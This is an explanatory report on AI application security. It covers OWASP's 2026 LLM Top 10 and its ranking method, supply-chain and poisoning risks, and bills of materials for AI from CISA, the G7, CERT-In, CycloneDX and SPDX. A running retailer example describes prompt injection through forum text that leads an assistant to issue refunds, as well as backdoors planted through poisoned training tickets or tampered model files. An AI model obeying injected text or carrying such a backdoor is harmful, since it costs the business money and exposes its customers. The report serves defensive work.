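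Unbounded Consumption rose because practitioners now worry more about cost. An attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, since the agent may reason at length, call other services and retry failed steps. A limit on messages per minute doesn't prevent this if each message is expensive to process, so the retailer would also need a spending limit for each customer.

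DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, through prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains weaknesses that pass an attack on or amplify it: hidden context, vector weaknesses, output handling and excessive agency. At the centre are the harms of leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation.

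The list therefore ranks causes against effects. When the forum thread leads to a refund, prompt injection gives the attacker access and excessive agency allows that access to cause a loss. A retailer that worked through the list in order might spend months on the first problem, which nobody can fully solve, before reaching the third, which a cap on refunds would largely contain.

### Three quarters votes, one quarter incidents

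For earlier editions, OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. In 2026 the vote carried 75% of the weight and incident data the other 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads kept the vote dominant because they did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgement of people who do the work.

Accounts of the list give two correct figures for the size of its dataset, 7,714 and 6,639. Steve Wilson, founder and co-chair of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes the list, explained the difference to ReversingLabs. The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. About one in seven records (1,075) had too little detail to classify, so the ranking is based on the remaining 6,639.

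Even 6,639 incidents cannot be used to estimate how likely each risk is, because the total number of systems they came from is unknown. The ATLAS case studies have the same limitation. OWASP's list for web applications, however, draws on data from more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), so OWASP can calculate the share that had a given flaw.

The simplest way to apply the weights would be to give each entry a vote score V and an incident score D, both from 0 to 100, and calculate

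combined score = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × D.

The scores below are invented, and OWASP's own calculation may differ, but they show how such a rule could reorder entries.

| Entry | Vote score (invented) | Incident score (invented) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 98 | 15 | 77.25 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 55 | 20 | 46.25 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 90 | 52.50 |

Misinformation would come last of the three on votes alone, but it overtakes Hidden Context Exposure once incidents are included. Under this rule, an entry overtakes another when its lead in the incident data is more than three times its deficit in the vote. Here the lead is 70 points and the deficit is 15, well above that threshold. Because a lead in the incident data cannot exceed 100 points, an entry that trails by more than about 33 points in the vote stays behind regardless of its incidents. This fits the project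 leads' description of a weighting that can move an entry by a tier but cannot rewrite the list.

Averaging ranks instead of scores probably would not have produced the published order. Prompt Injection would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone, ranking 11th at best. Since it came first in the vote, its weighted average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Votes and incidents closely agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it came second in both, it would average 2 and take first place. Prompt Injection must therefore have stayed first for another reason, perhaps a very large lead in vote scores or a decision by the editors.

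### Where the voters and the record disagreed

The project leads attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". They argue that teams work so hard to block these attacks that few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the low count is weak evidence for it, because on this reading either a high or a low count would confirm that prompt injection is a serious risk. Testing the explanation would require knowing how many attacks people attempted and how many the defences stopped.

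There are at least two other possible reasons for the low count. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant leak a customer list, a classifier may file the incident under Sensitive Information Disclosure because the record describes the leak. The choice of source may also lower the count, since vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, and an attack on one retailer's assistant through a forum thread would probably never appear there.

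The defence effect also seems to conflict with Wilson's comments to ReversingLabs that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes, and that attackers' methods are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both can be true if the effective defences lie outside the model. If an injection fools the assistant but a refund cap limits the loss, it does little harm and probably goes unreported. The low count would then be due to refund caps and narrow permissions, and would reveal little about how well filters catch hostile text.

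Voters, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. OWASP defines it as output that is wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. An invented return period was an embarrassment when the retailer's assistant only answered questions, but it costs the retailer money now that the assistant can issue refunds.

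Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* persuasively attributes the voters' low ranking to security practitioners' focus on attackers, since these failures often involve none. OWASP's choice of data probably widened the gap, because a database of AI harms will contain many cases in which a model was just wrong. The voters may have been judging security in a narrower sense than the database covers, but the retailer has to pay for the mistaken refunds however the failure is classified.

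Respan reports that votes and incidents agreed most closely on Sensitive Information Disclosure, and that OWASP has the highest confidence in that entry. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, instead names Excessive Agency in the September announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Zenity sells security for agents, but Help Net Security also reports that both votes and data supported the rise of Excessive Agency.

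### Supply chain and poisoning

The poisoning and supply chain entries matter most for a system built from third-party components. According to Respan's comparison of the three editions, poisoning fell from third in 2023 to fourth in 2025 and is now fifth, while supply chain rose from fifth to third and is now fourth. Both dropped one place in the latest edition because Excessive Agency moved above them.

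The supply-chain entry covers ordinary software as well as training data, base models, adapters, the services that convert or merge models, and the platforms that run them. The Japanese translation of the 2025 text, *LLM03:2025 サプライチェーン (Supply Chain)*, lists outdated third-party packages first, then licences, which can cause trouble when a company mixes software and datasets released on different terms. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* identifies adapters as a newer risk because people now share them on hubs much as they share whole models.

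Conversion services are easy to overlook. Suppose the retailer picks a reputable base model but needs it in a smaller format to save memory. An engineer finds a converted copy uploaded by a stranger, or sends the original through a free online converter. Either way, a third party has had a chance to change the weights, and the converted model may still carry the original maker's model card.

The 2026 edition widened the entry to cover this failure, in which a model is not the one it is presented as. Respan explains that model cards and repository pages describe a model's origin but do not guarantee it, so OWASP's defences rely on integrity checks, signatures and file hashes. The 2025 entry also recommended verifiable sources and tests for anomalies in models and data from suppliers. For the retailer, this would mean doing the conversion itself, starting from a file whose hash matches the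 one the model's maker published.

An article in SC Media connects OWASP's defences to three real cases. In PoisonGPT, a manipulated model passed tests but produced false information. In ShadowRay, attackers exploited unsecured software that runs AI workloads, stealing credentials and moving deeper into their victims' networks. LeftoverLocals was a leak of data from graphics processor memory that could let one user of a shared machine read another's chat session.

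A trusted hash would help only with the first of these, by revealing that the manipulated model differed from the genuine one. ShadowRay required secure configuration and restricted access, and LeftoverLocals required an update from the hardware's maker. In either case, a company could have used an inventory to find out that it had the affected software or processors. A single entry that covers all three is a useful reminder, but marking "supply chain" as done gives almost no information about which of these measures a team has taken.

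The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering that changes how a model behaves. Its definition includes manipulating pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. The retailer's search model produces an embedding for every passage in the document index and uses these embeddings to find passages relevant to a question.

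According to Respan, the 2026 entry extends poisoning to any point at which a system takes in, transforms, retrieves or reuses data, and to the distribution of models. It also covers attacks that use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety behaviour or install a trigger. At the retailer, a contractor who runs the adapter's training job could do this by adding a few examples of his own.

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor, so the better opportunities for defence come before and after training. Before training, the retailer could search the tickets for clusters of near-identical complaints. It could also keep an exact copy of each training set, so that if a poisoned ticket turns up later, the engineers can find the adapters trained on it and retrain them without it.

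The supply-chain and poisoning entries overlap, as OWASP acknowledged in 2025 when it explained that the first covers the supply-chain side of risks that also appear under the second. In practice, the supply-chain entry is about whether an acquired part can be trusted, and the poisoning entry is about whether someone has corrupted what a model learns or retrieves. On that reading, events at the retailer would be classified roughly as follows.

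| Event | Supply Chain | Data and Model Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| The serving library has a known vulnerability | Yes | No |
| The base model's licence forbids commercial use | Yes | No |
| A customer writes tickets to mislead the adapter | Arguably | Yes |
| The base model arrives with a backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| A forum post in the index gives a false returns policy | Arguably | Yes |

The uncertain cases involve text that outsiders wrote but no supplier sold or published as a component. The tickets and forum posts belong in the supply chain if it is defined broadly, but a purchasing department would probably disagree because it never bought them. The retailer should name someone responsible for this material, or the buyers and the engineers may each assume that the other group checks it.

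The false returns policy also shows how poisoning differs from prompt injection. The post contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through. If the post contained an instruction to the assistant to issue a refund, it would also be a prompt injection.

### When the model becomes an actor

The 2026 list covers risks that arise when a model is one component of an application. The project leads refer readers to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications once the model has tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the agentic list to 9 December 2025.

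The two lists overlap, because the LLM list still includes Excessive Agency, which is about tools. Mend.io suggests sorting AI components by capability, asking whether each can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to and what depends on that. The retailer's assistant calls one tool, which moves money through an outside company, so it is already partly an actor even if it keeps no customer information after the chat ends. According to Respan, OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

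The agentic list has its own supply-chain entry, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), which extends to components that an agent may pick up while running, such as tools, plug-ins, prompt templates and other agents. Most supply-chain checks happen before release. An engineer can verify a base model's hash once and then leave the file unchanged, but an agent that regularly searches a public registry for tools may be using different code within the same day, and an inventory made at release will not include it. The poisoned OpenClaw skill that MITRE analysed is an example of this kind of attack.

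For now the retailer has little exposure to ASI04, since its engineers wrote the refund tool and the assistant cannot add others. That would change if they let the assistant find courier or warehouse tools by itself. They would then need to restrict it to approved tools, keep each tool at a fixed version, and be able to switch any of them off quickly.

The 2023 edition of the OWASP LLM list had an entry called Insecure Plugin Design, which OWASP later dropped. Respan reports that its contents went partly to Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and partly to Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. The distinction is useful for assessing tools because either problem can occur without the other. For example, a well-made tool from a trusted source can still have far too much power.

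The project leads' main advice applies to both lists: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Like NIST, they recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, supports this view in ReversingLabs. He argues that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that they can follow fixed rules even when the model's behaviour varies.

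Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects the industry to respond with more gates and approval steps. He points out that an agent generates its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so nobody can approve that behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that notice failures quickly and adapt, and he thinks limiting an agent's powers also limits its ability to find and fix its own security gaps.

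His argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. If an agent breaks a test version of a program, fast feedback may be enough, because engineers can restore the old version. A refund is harder to reverse once the money has reached a criminal's account. The retailer can set a maximum payout without predicting everything the model might do, and the cap will work on the first attack, before there is any feedback to learn from.

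OWASP has also started to address controls. In September it announced the donation of an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce limits on running agents.

### The machine learning list and the AI Exchange

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers models in general, including non-chat classifiers. The retailer might use one to flag suspicious orders, and a fraudster could then try evasion, listed as input manipulation. Other entries cover stealing a model and working out whether a particular person's data was used to train it. The list also has one entry for attacks on the AI supply chain and separate entries for data poisoning and model poisoning, which the LLM list combines.

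The list never got beyond draft version 0.3. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, an independent reference page from before the 2026 edition, calls it dormant and says OWASP's coverage of traditional machine learning is thin as a result. Teams can still use the draft to check for attacks that the LLM list leaves out, but a contract or policy that refers to it relies on an unfinished document. NIST's taxonomy is a better source of current detail on attacks against classifiers.

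The OWASP AI Exchange covers far more ground than any of the Top Tens. It is a free online guide to threats against both predictive and generative AI, and volunteers keep revising it. The Exchange groups threats by whether the attacker acts through ordinary use of the model, during development, or against the running system by conventional means, and it describes controls for each threat. An engineer who has learned from a Top Ten that poisoning is a risk can use the Exchange to compare ways of reducing it, including checking the quality of training data and managing suppliers.

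Unlike a ranked list, the Exchange also feeds into formal standards. Its contributors have supplied material for ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on the security of AI systems, and for the European cybersecurity standard intended to support the EU's AI Act. An organisation that follows those standards may be using the Exchange's ideas without having read it. Because the Exchange is so broad, however, it doesn't give a busy team a list of ten things to read first.

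### Awareness document or checklist

Critics of top tens object that organisations treat them as checklists. For example, a supplier writes "compliant with the OWASP Top 10" on a questionnaire and the buyer files the answer, without either learning whether the product is safe. OWASP does not certify anyone against the LLM list, which has no audit procedure or standard of evidence. CyberSaint states that neither the LLM list nor the agentic one is a compliance framework.

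OWASP's download page describes the list in slightly more ambitious terms than "awareness" suggests, as a guide to the most critical risks with "practical explanations, attack scenarios, and actionable mitigations" for developers, architects, security teams and security executives. The list does not set a passing standard. But OWASP publishes mappings from it to ATLAS, CWE and NIST's frameworks, which Invicti recommends especially to compliance teams, so it is unsurprising when such teams build forms around the ten entries.

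Using the list as a checklist causes at least three practical problems. The first is that the numbering changes between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. If the retailer's old test report states that the assistant passed LLM06, a reader with the new list will think that someone tested its spending limits. Respan recommends recording the edition with every finding.

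A second problem is that a tester may not be able to reach every entry. Someone with access only to the chat window can try prompt injection but cannot examine the supply chain or the training data. Respan notes that testing those entries requires access to the build process, the model store and the data ingestion path. Respan sells testing software, but here it advises against trusting a clean result from a test of the chat alone. A report should mark such entries as untested, because readers will otherwise assume they passed.

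Finally, a checklist gives all ten risks equal weight, although their priority depends on the application. The retailer would do well to begin with Excessive Agency. A company that uses the same model to summarise public documents, with no tools and no private data, could put that entry near the bottom and start with misinformation.

A checklist is still useful to a small shop that buys a finished assistant and may have no security staff. By prompting the shop to ask where the model came from and what the refund tool can do, it gives the shop more to go on than a sales presentation. The answers are more useful if the buyer asks for evidence with each one. For the supply-chain entry, the seller could provide the model's exact version, its hash and a list of the software that runs it. For Excessive Agency, the seller could demonstrate what happens when the model requests a refund of ten thousand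 pounds.

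## What governments say a bill of materials for AI should contain

A buyer who asks for a model's exact version, its hash and a list of the software that runs it is asking for part of a bill of materials. In 2026, government agencies published two lists of what a full one should contain. One covers all software, and the other adds elements for models, datasets and other parts of an AI system. The AI list came out first, in May, but the agencies present it as an addition to an ordinary SBOM, so this section begins with the general list.

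### Seventeen fields and six practices

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the general list, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, including those of Germany, France, India and Japan. A draft was open for public comment until 3 October 2025, according to CISA. The final version replaces a 2021 list by another US agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

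| | Kept from 2021 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About the SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author signature, SBOM version, data format name, data format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |
| About each component | Producer (formerly supplier), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

The hash is probably the most useful addition, because an SBOM that met the 2021 version could name a library without giving the recipient any way to check that the file on a server was the one described. The generation context records the stage at which the author made the SBOM, which matters because an SBOM made from source code may list different components from one made by analysing the finished program.

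CISA changed "supplier" to "producer" because the old term was ambiguous, particularly when software came through a distributor. The field now contains the name of the organisation that created the component.

The six practices concern how people make and share an SBOM:

- Coverage: list every component, including the dependencies of dependencies.
- Frequency: issue a new SBOM with every new version of the software.
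- Accommodation of updates: correct errors promptly, and expect corrections from others.
- Distribution and delivery: get the SBOM quickly to those who need it, and let them load it into their security tools.
- Machine-processable data: use a widely supported format, which at present means SPDX or CycloneDX.
- Explicitly identifying unknown information: mark each gap and give the reason for it.

The coverage requirement has changed most. The 2021 version asked only for top-level dependencies, so the retailer could have met it by listing its serving library and leaving out the libraries it depends on. CISA now wants the list to be full enough that a recipient who hears of a new vulnerability can rule it out if the affected component isn't listed. That inference is safe only if the list is complete, and an author's signature doesn't prove that it is.

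### Unknown or withheld

If an SBOM lacks a value for one of these fields, CISA expects the author to state whether they do not know the value or are withholding it. The 2021 version did not distinguish between the two. CISA also says that authors should have a process for recipients to ask about redacted security information, and that recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

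The reason for a gap in an SBOM can affect what the recipient does next. Suppose the payment company gives the retailer an SBOM with no version number for its encryption library. If the company is withholding the version, it can still tell the retailer, when asked, whether a new vulnerability affects the library, but it may be unable to if it doesn't know the version itself.

The rule is limited because an SBOM reflects only what its own author knows. If the maker of the retailer's base model refuses to disclose its training data, the correct entry is "withheld" in the maker's SBOM but "unknown" in the retailer's. Someone who reads only the retailer's SBOM can't tell whether anyone knows what the training data was. A link to the maker's SBOM would solve this, if the maker has published one.

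None of CISA's 17 fields covers training data, so this case arises only with the AI list. The G7 text has an instruction to write "unknown" when the author lacks a version number or a model's hash, but no separate instruction for values the author is withholding. Since the G7 elements supplement the general ones, an author can reasonably apply CISA's rule to both.

### Whether model weights count

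CISA applies its minimum elements to AI software and says AI systems can be components, but two passages leave it unclear whether an SBOM must list a model's weights. In the first, CISA allows SBOM authors to leave out non-code files, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. In the second, it defines the component hash as the result of hashing "an executable component artifact".

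A SafeTensors file contains no executable code, so an author could comply with CISA's text and still omit the retailer's base model. The case for including a pickle file is stronger because it can run code. A company that switches to the safer format therefore has less reason to list its model, which CISA presumably didn't intend.

CISA probably allows authors to list weights without requiring them to. It permits them to omit non-code files but doesn't recommend it, and a model is surely relevant to security, which favors listing weights. But CISA also acknowledges that AI systems may have components that the minimum elements don't capture, adds no elements for them, and refers readers to the G7 text.

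This weakens the inference that CISA wants the retailer's customers and partners to draw. If researchers report a backdoor in a popular base model, a partner can't conclude that the assistant is safe just because its SBOM lists no model. The SBOM's author may have treated the weights as a non-code file and left them out.

The G7 text mostly fixes the problem. It repeats the phrase about an executable artifact but gives the hash of the weights or model file as an example. The working group describes its examples as illustrative, so a supplier could still object to providing that hash. A buyer who wants a hash of the weights should ask for it explicitly.

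### The G7's seven clusters

The AI list grew out of BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper that the German cybersecurity agency and its G7 partners released on 12 June. The paper proposed broad groups of information, called clusters, and left the contents of each for later. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* calls it a "Food for Thought" paper, endorsed during Canada's G7 presidency.

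Experts from the agencies revised those contents from August 2025 to February 2026, adding some clusters and dropping others. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements*, which lists 50 elements in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when, with what tool and in what format; how components relate |
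| System-level properties | 9 | The system's name, parts, producer and version; how data moves through it; what it is for |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, design, training, licence and limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, contents, origin, sensitivity, hash and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system; a link to a hardware inventory |
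| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contact information, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime |

Outside developers used BSI's publication to make a machine-readable edition of the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026). Their edition numbers the same 50 elements.

Nine of the ten metadata elements match CISA's nine. The tenth, the dependency relationship, is broader than CISA's component field of nearly the same name. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs in order to operate. The G7 definition covers both inclusion and derivation, where one component largely descends from another. A converted copy of a base model runs without the original, so an author using CISA's definition might not mention the original. If researchers later found a backdoor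 in the original, the retailer would need a record linking its copy to that model.

Most elements in the system cluster are labels, such as a name and a version. Data flow is more informative because it covers how data moves between the system's parts and the outside services it calls. It is therefore the clearest place to record that forum threads enter the retailer's index and that refund instructions go to the payment company. Another element, data usage, covers matters such as whether anyone logs customers' messages or uses them to improve the model.

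The models cluster allows several producers for one model, because one company may have pre-trained it and another fine-tuned it. The working group put a model's lineage, meaning the models it descends from, under model description alongside capabilities and known weaknesses, rather than giving it its own element. An author can also record lineage as a dependency relationship, which is better because a program can follow a link more reliably than it can interpret a paragraph.

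For datasets, provenance covers who contributed the data, how they collected it, and how it was later cleaned or labelled. The sensitivity element covers personal, copyrighted and classified material. The cluster has no element for a dataset's version or date. The retailer's collection of support tickets grows every week, so the entries for two training sets with the same name could differ only in their hashes, which wouldn't show which set is newer.

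It is also unclear where the document index belongs. The dataset examples cover training and evaluation data, while databases are listed among the system's components. If the retailer lists the index as a component, it may not think to record the index's provenance, even though an attacker can plant text in the index far more easily than in the base model's training data.

The serving library also fits in two clusters. The system cluster includes all software dependencies and frameworks, and the infrastructure cluster includes the software needed to deliver and run the system, so anyone looking for a vulnerable library should search both.

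One element of the security cluster covers controls, which can be general, such as encryption, or specific to AI, such as filters against prompt injection. The other three elements cover certifications, a link to the producer's security.txt file (which tells researchers how to report a vulnerability), and links to information about whether known vulnerabilities are exploitable in the system. The last cluster covers performance indicators such as robustness tests, uptime and response times.

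According to the working group, all the clusters except metadata are equally important. This is hard to accept from a security point of view, because an uptime figure rarely helps anyone detect a tampered model.

### Part of the retailer's record

The most valuable elements for security let someone act when a problem is reported with a part, or see how far an attack could spread. The invented example below shows how the retailer might fill in eight of them.

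| Element | Entry for the assistant | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The hub's name for the base model and its exact revision | Is this the model in the warning? |
| Model hash value | Separate hashes for the base model, adapter and search model | Has someone changed the file? |
| Model description | The retailer converted the base model from the maker's own file; the adapter builds on that copy | Would a backdoor in the original affect the assistant? |
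| Dataset provenance | Customers and staff wrote the tickets from 2022 to 2026; engineers removed names and near-identical complaints | Could an outsider have planted examples? |
| Dataset hash | One hash for each training set | Which exact set contained the poisoned ticket? |
| System data flow | Manuals and forum threads go to the index, then to the model; refund instructions go to the refund tool and the payment company | What can outside text reach? |
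| Infrastructure software | The serving library's version and all its dependencies | Does the new CVE apply? |
| Security controls | A member of staff approves every refund above £50 | How much could one attack cost? |

Another row would record where the base model's training data came from, and the retailer would probably enter "unknown". That entry would still be worth making, because it shows that the retailer looked for the information and didn't find it.

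The data flow and security controls rows help most with attacks on the running application, but they describe what the retailer intended when it wrote the record. If an engineer later raises the approval limit to £500 and forgets to issue a new SBOM, the record will still show the old, lower limit.

The working group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own, and wants organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Recording the exact version of the serving library improves security only if a person or a program compares it with newly published vulnerabilities.

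### The missing field for autonomy

The working group considered including an element for a system's level of decision-making or autonomy. It recognised that the element could help people judge how much damage a compromise might do, and that AI agents were making the question more pressing. But it left the element out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

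This reason is legal and diplomatic, and it does not make the information less useful. Two shops could run the same model, adapter and serving library, but the assistant in one issues refunds by itself, while in the other it drafts them for staff to approve. Their entries for models, datasets and software would be identical, yet a backdoor could cost the first shop far more.

A careful author could describe the difference under data flow or security controls, as the retailer's table does, but a buyer comparing 50 suppliers would then have to read 50 differently worded descriptions. A simple scale, perhaps from "suggests an action" to "acts without approval", would make comparison easier, though the agencies would first have to agree on its levels.

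The outside developers' machine-readable edition includes "autonomy level" in its definition of model properties. The G7 text does not contain that term, so organisations that use the edition should take their definitions from the original.

### Whether a voluntary list can set a minimum

Allan Friedman led CISA's work on SBOMs from August 2021 to July 2025. When the G7 list appeared, he told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked much of it but found many of the clusters hard to measure or even define consistently across organisations (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*). A month later, he and Nick Leiserson expanded on this criticism in a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

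Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, compare the G7 text with NTIA's original minimum elements. NTIA intended its elements as a baseline and included what it considered necessary. The G7 agencies state that their elements are not mandatory, which Friedman and Leiserson think makes it hard to treat them as a baseline. They also object that elements such as security controls and model input-output properties are open-ended, and that organisations would need a shared vocabulary to fill them in consistently. Finally, they criticise the agencies for writing the list without the broad public process that produced the first SBOM elements. Friedman ran much of that earlier process, so he is well placed to make the comparison but is not neutral.

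The memo lists the number of G7 fields as 48, but the text contains 50. The memo doesn't explain its count, though the argument doesn't depend on this number.

The weaker objection is that the list is voluntary. CISA's July text creates no new requirements either, but it can still serve as a baseline because anyone can check whether an SBOM has a component's version and hash. Buyers can also make a voluntary list binding on their suppliers by contract. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the guidance may become an important reference point for contracts and procurement.

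That would make vagueness more of a problem. Suppose the retailer's contract with an AI supplier requires all 50 elements, and under "security controls" the supplier writes "input and output filters". The supplier has arguably met the contract, yet the retailer knows almost nothing about what the filters catch. Another supplier might write 40 pages and be in the same legal position. A minimum is useful only if both sides can tell whether it has been met, and several of the G7 elements are too vague for that.

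### Eighteen fields to start with

Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list as a starting point for discussion. It has nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, on top of a full SBOM for the system's software. They set aside five further fields as harder to standardise.

| | Each dataset | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version or date, location | Name, version, identifiers |
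| Integrity | Integrity reference | Integrity reference |
| Governance | Sensitivity, licence | Licence |
| Provenance and context | Supplier, creator, supporting documentation | Supplier, origin, lineage, supporting documentation |
| Harder to standardise | Origin, lineage, country of origin, processing history | Role in the system |

An integrity reference is a hash or another cryptographic identifier that identifies one exact version. The term is broader than "hash" so that it covers collections too large or scattered for a single hash, such as thousands of documents in a shared folder.

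The list distinguishes between a model's supplier, from which the user obtained it, and its origin, the organisation that created it. Neither CISA nor the G7 has a field for the supplier in this sense. Suppose an engineer at the retailer downloads a converted copy of a famous model from a stranger's account. A record with only a producer field would name the laboratory that made the original. The identifier might include the stranger's account name, but someone would have to notice it. A record with both fields filled in would clearly show that the copy came from someone other than the laboratory.

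The shorter list also helps the retailer by giving datasets a version or date and by explicitly covering data used for retrieval, which means the document index clearly belongs in the record. But it has no equivalent of the G7's data flow or security controls, so the accompanying SBOM would list the refund tool as software without indicating that it can pay out money unsupervised. Friedman and Leiserson accept this limitation. They expect such a record to show what a system consists of, not how it behaves at a particular moment.

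They are less clear about the four harder dataset fields. They note that makers of the largest commercial models often treat training data as a trade secret, so several of these fields would often be empty for the most widely used models. They argue that this is no reason to leave the fields out of a minimum, because authors can record the gaps explicitly and visible gaps may put pressure on suppliers. Their draft legislation includes all four among 21 fields for officials to consider. Adding all four to the minimum would make the list longer and much harder to complete than the 18 fields suggest.

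### Requiring suppliers to know their parts

The memo also describes a way to begin before anyone agrees on which fields to include. A government or a large customer would require suppliers to know what is in their AI products, answer questions about the risks, and keep track of what they do not know. Suppliers could keep this information in any form and wouldn't have to hand it over. Friedman and Leiserson cite the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to keep an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it but lets the companies decide the details.

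Under such a duty, customers could expect a supplier to assess new information, such as a report of a poisoned dataset, and to respond if its product is affected. They could also ask about a particular component or source. For example, a European company might ask whether a supplier trained its model on data collected outside any data protection regime. It could accept a certificate or an outside assessment instead of the full list of datasets.

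This would suit the retailer fairly well. It has no staff to analyse the payment company's SBOM, and when a new vulnerability is reported, it wants a prompt answer to the question "are you affected?"

The weakness is that the retailer has to trust the supplier's answer, and a supplier with no inventory can reply "no" as quickly as one that has checked. Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification as partial remedies, but they don't think a purely internal duty would be enough in the long run, and they want users to have the information themselves.

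They therefore recommend pursuing both approaches together. A working group of model makers, software suppliers, customers, researchers and agencies would write the minimum elements, while buyers phased in stronger requirements. Under their draft legislation, officials would have 540 days to settle the elements and another 180 to make them part of government contracts, or about two years in all. They want an independent civil society organisation to lead the process. Their own institute would be an obvious candidate, so they may have an interest in the proposal, though that doesn't make it wrong.

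The G7 agencies call their list "a first step", do not claim that it is exhaustive, and expect to revise it as technology and law change. That is a fair answer to complaints about gaps, such as the missing dataset version, but a weaker answer to the complaint about vagueness, because adding elements later will not make the existing ones clearer. The agencies could address both criticisms by marking a small core of elements that have definite answers and leaving the rest optional.

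### India's guidelines

India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published a list for AI on 9 July 2025, ten months before the G7 did. Its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (2025) extended earlier guidance on software to AI, hardware, cryptography and quantum computing, as Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* (2025) explains. The chapter on AI has its own table of minimum elements.

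The guidelines are not legally binding, although AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) treats them as a sign of the government's intentions. CERT-In emphasises purchasing more than the G7 agencies do. It recommends that all government, public-sector and essential-service organisations require an SBOM when they buy software, and encourages departments to make this mandatory. This advice concerns ordinary SBOMs, but it resembles the buyer pressure that Friedman and Leiserson want for AI.

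CERT-In also gives the example of a government body that hires a company to build a data analysis application. The application uses a database whose supplier has never made an SBOM, so the company writes one for the database itself. The retailer would have to do the same for a model whose maker publishes no bill of materials, writing "unknown" wherever it couldn't find the answer. CERT-In considers this second best, since ideally whoever creates a component also writes its SBOM.

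## How CycloneDX and SPDX record a model and its data

The retailer first has to choose a file format. CISA accepts CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), and both can describe models and datasets. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. A CycloneDX file is mostly a set of lists, with each component's details inside its entry. An SPDX 3 file is a graph that describes each item separately and then states how the items relate.

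### Versions and formal standing

Ecma International, a standards body, publishes CycloneDX as ECMA-424. CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, uses version 1.7, and so does the example in Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*.

SPDX 3.0, the first version with fields for AI, came out on 16 April 2024, and version 3.0.1 followed that December (SPDX, 2024). The Object Management Group, an industry standards consortium, issued 3.0 as a formal specification, *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX)* (2025). But ISO/IEC 5962:2021, the ISO standard still in force when voting on its replacement closed, describes SPDX 2.2.1, which has no AI fields.

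ISO (2026) is the draft meant to replace it. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 16 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. In June, ISO listed the voting as closed but still listed the document as a Draft International Standard. A contract that asks for "SPDX as standardised by ISO" should therefore name the version, since a supplier could otherwise deliver a 2.2.1 file, which has no proper place for a model.

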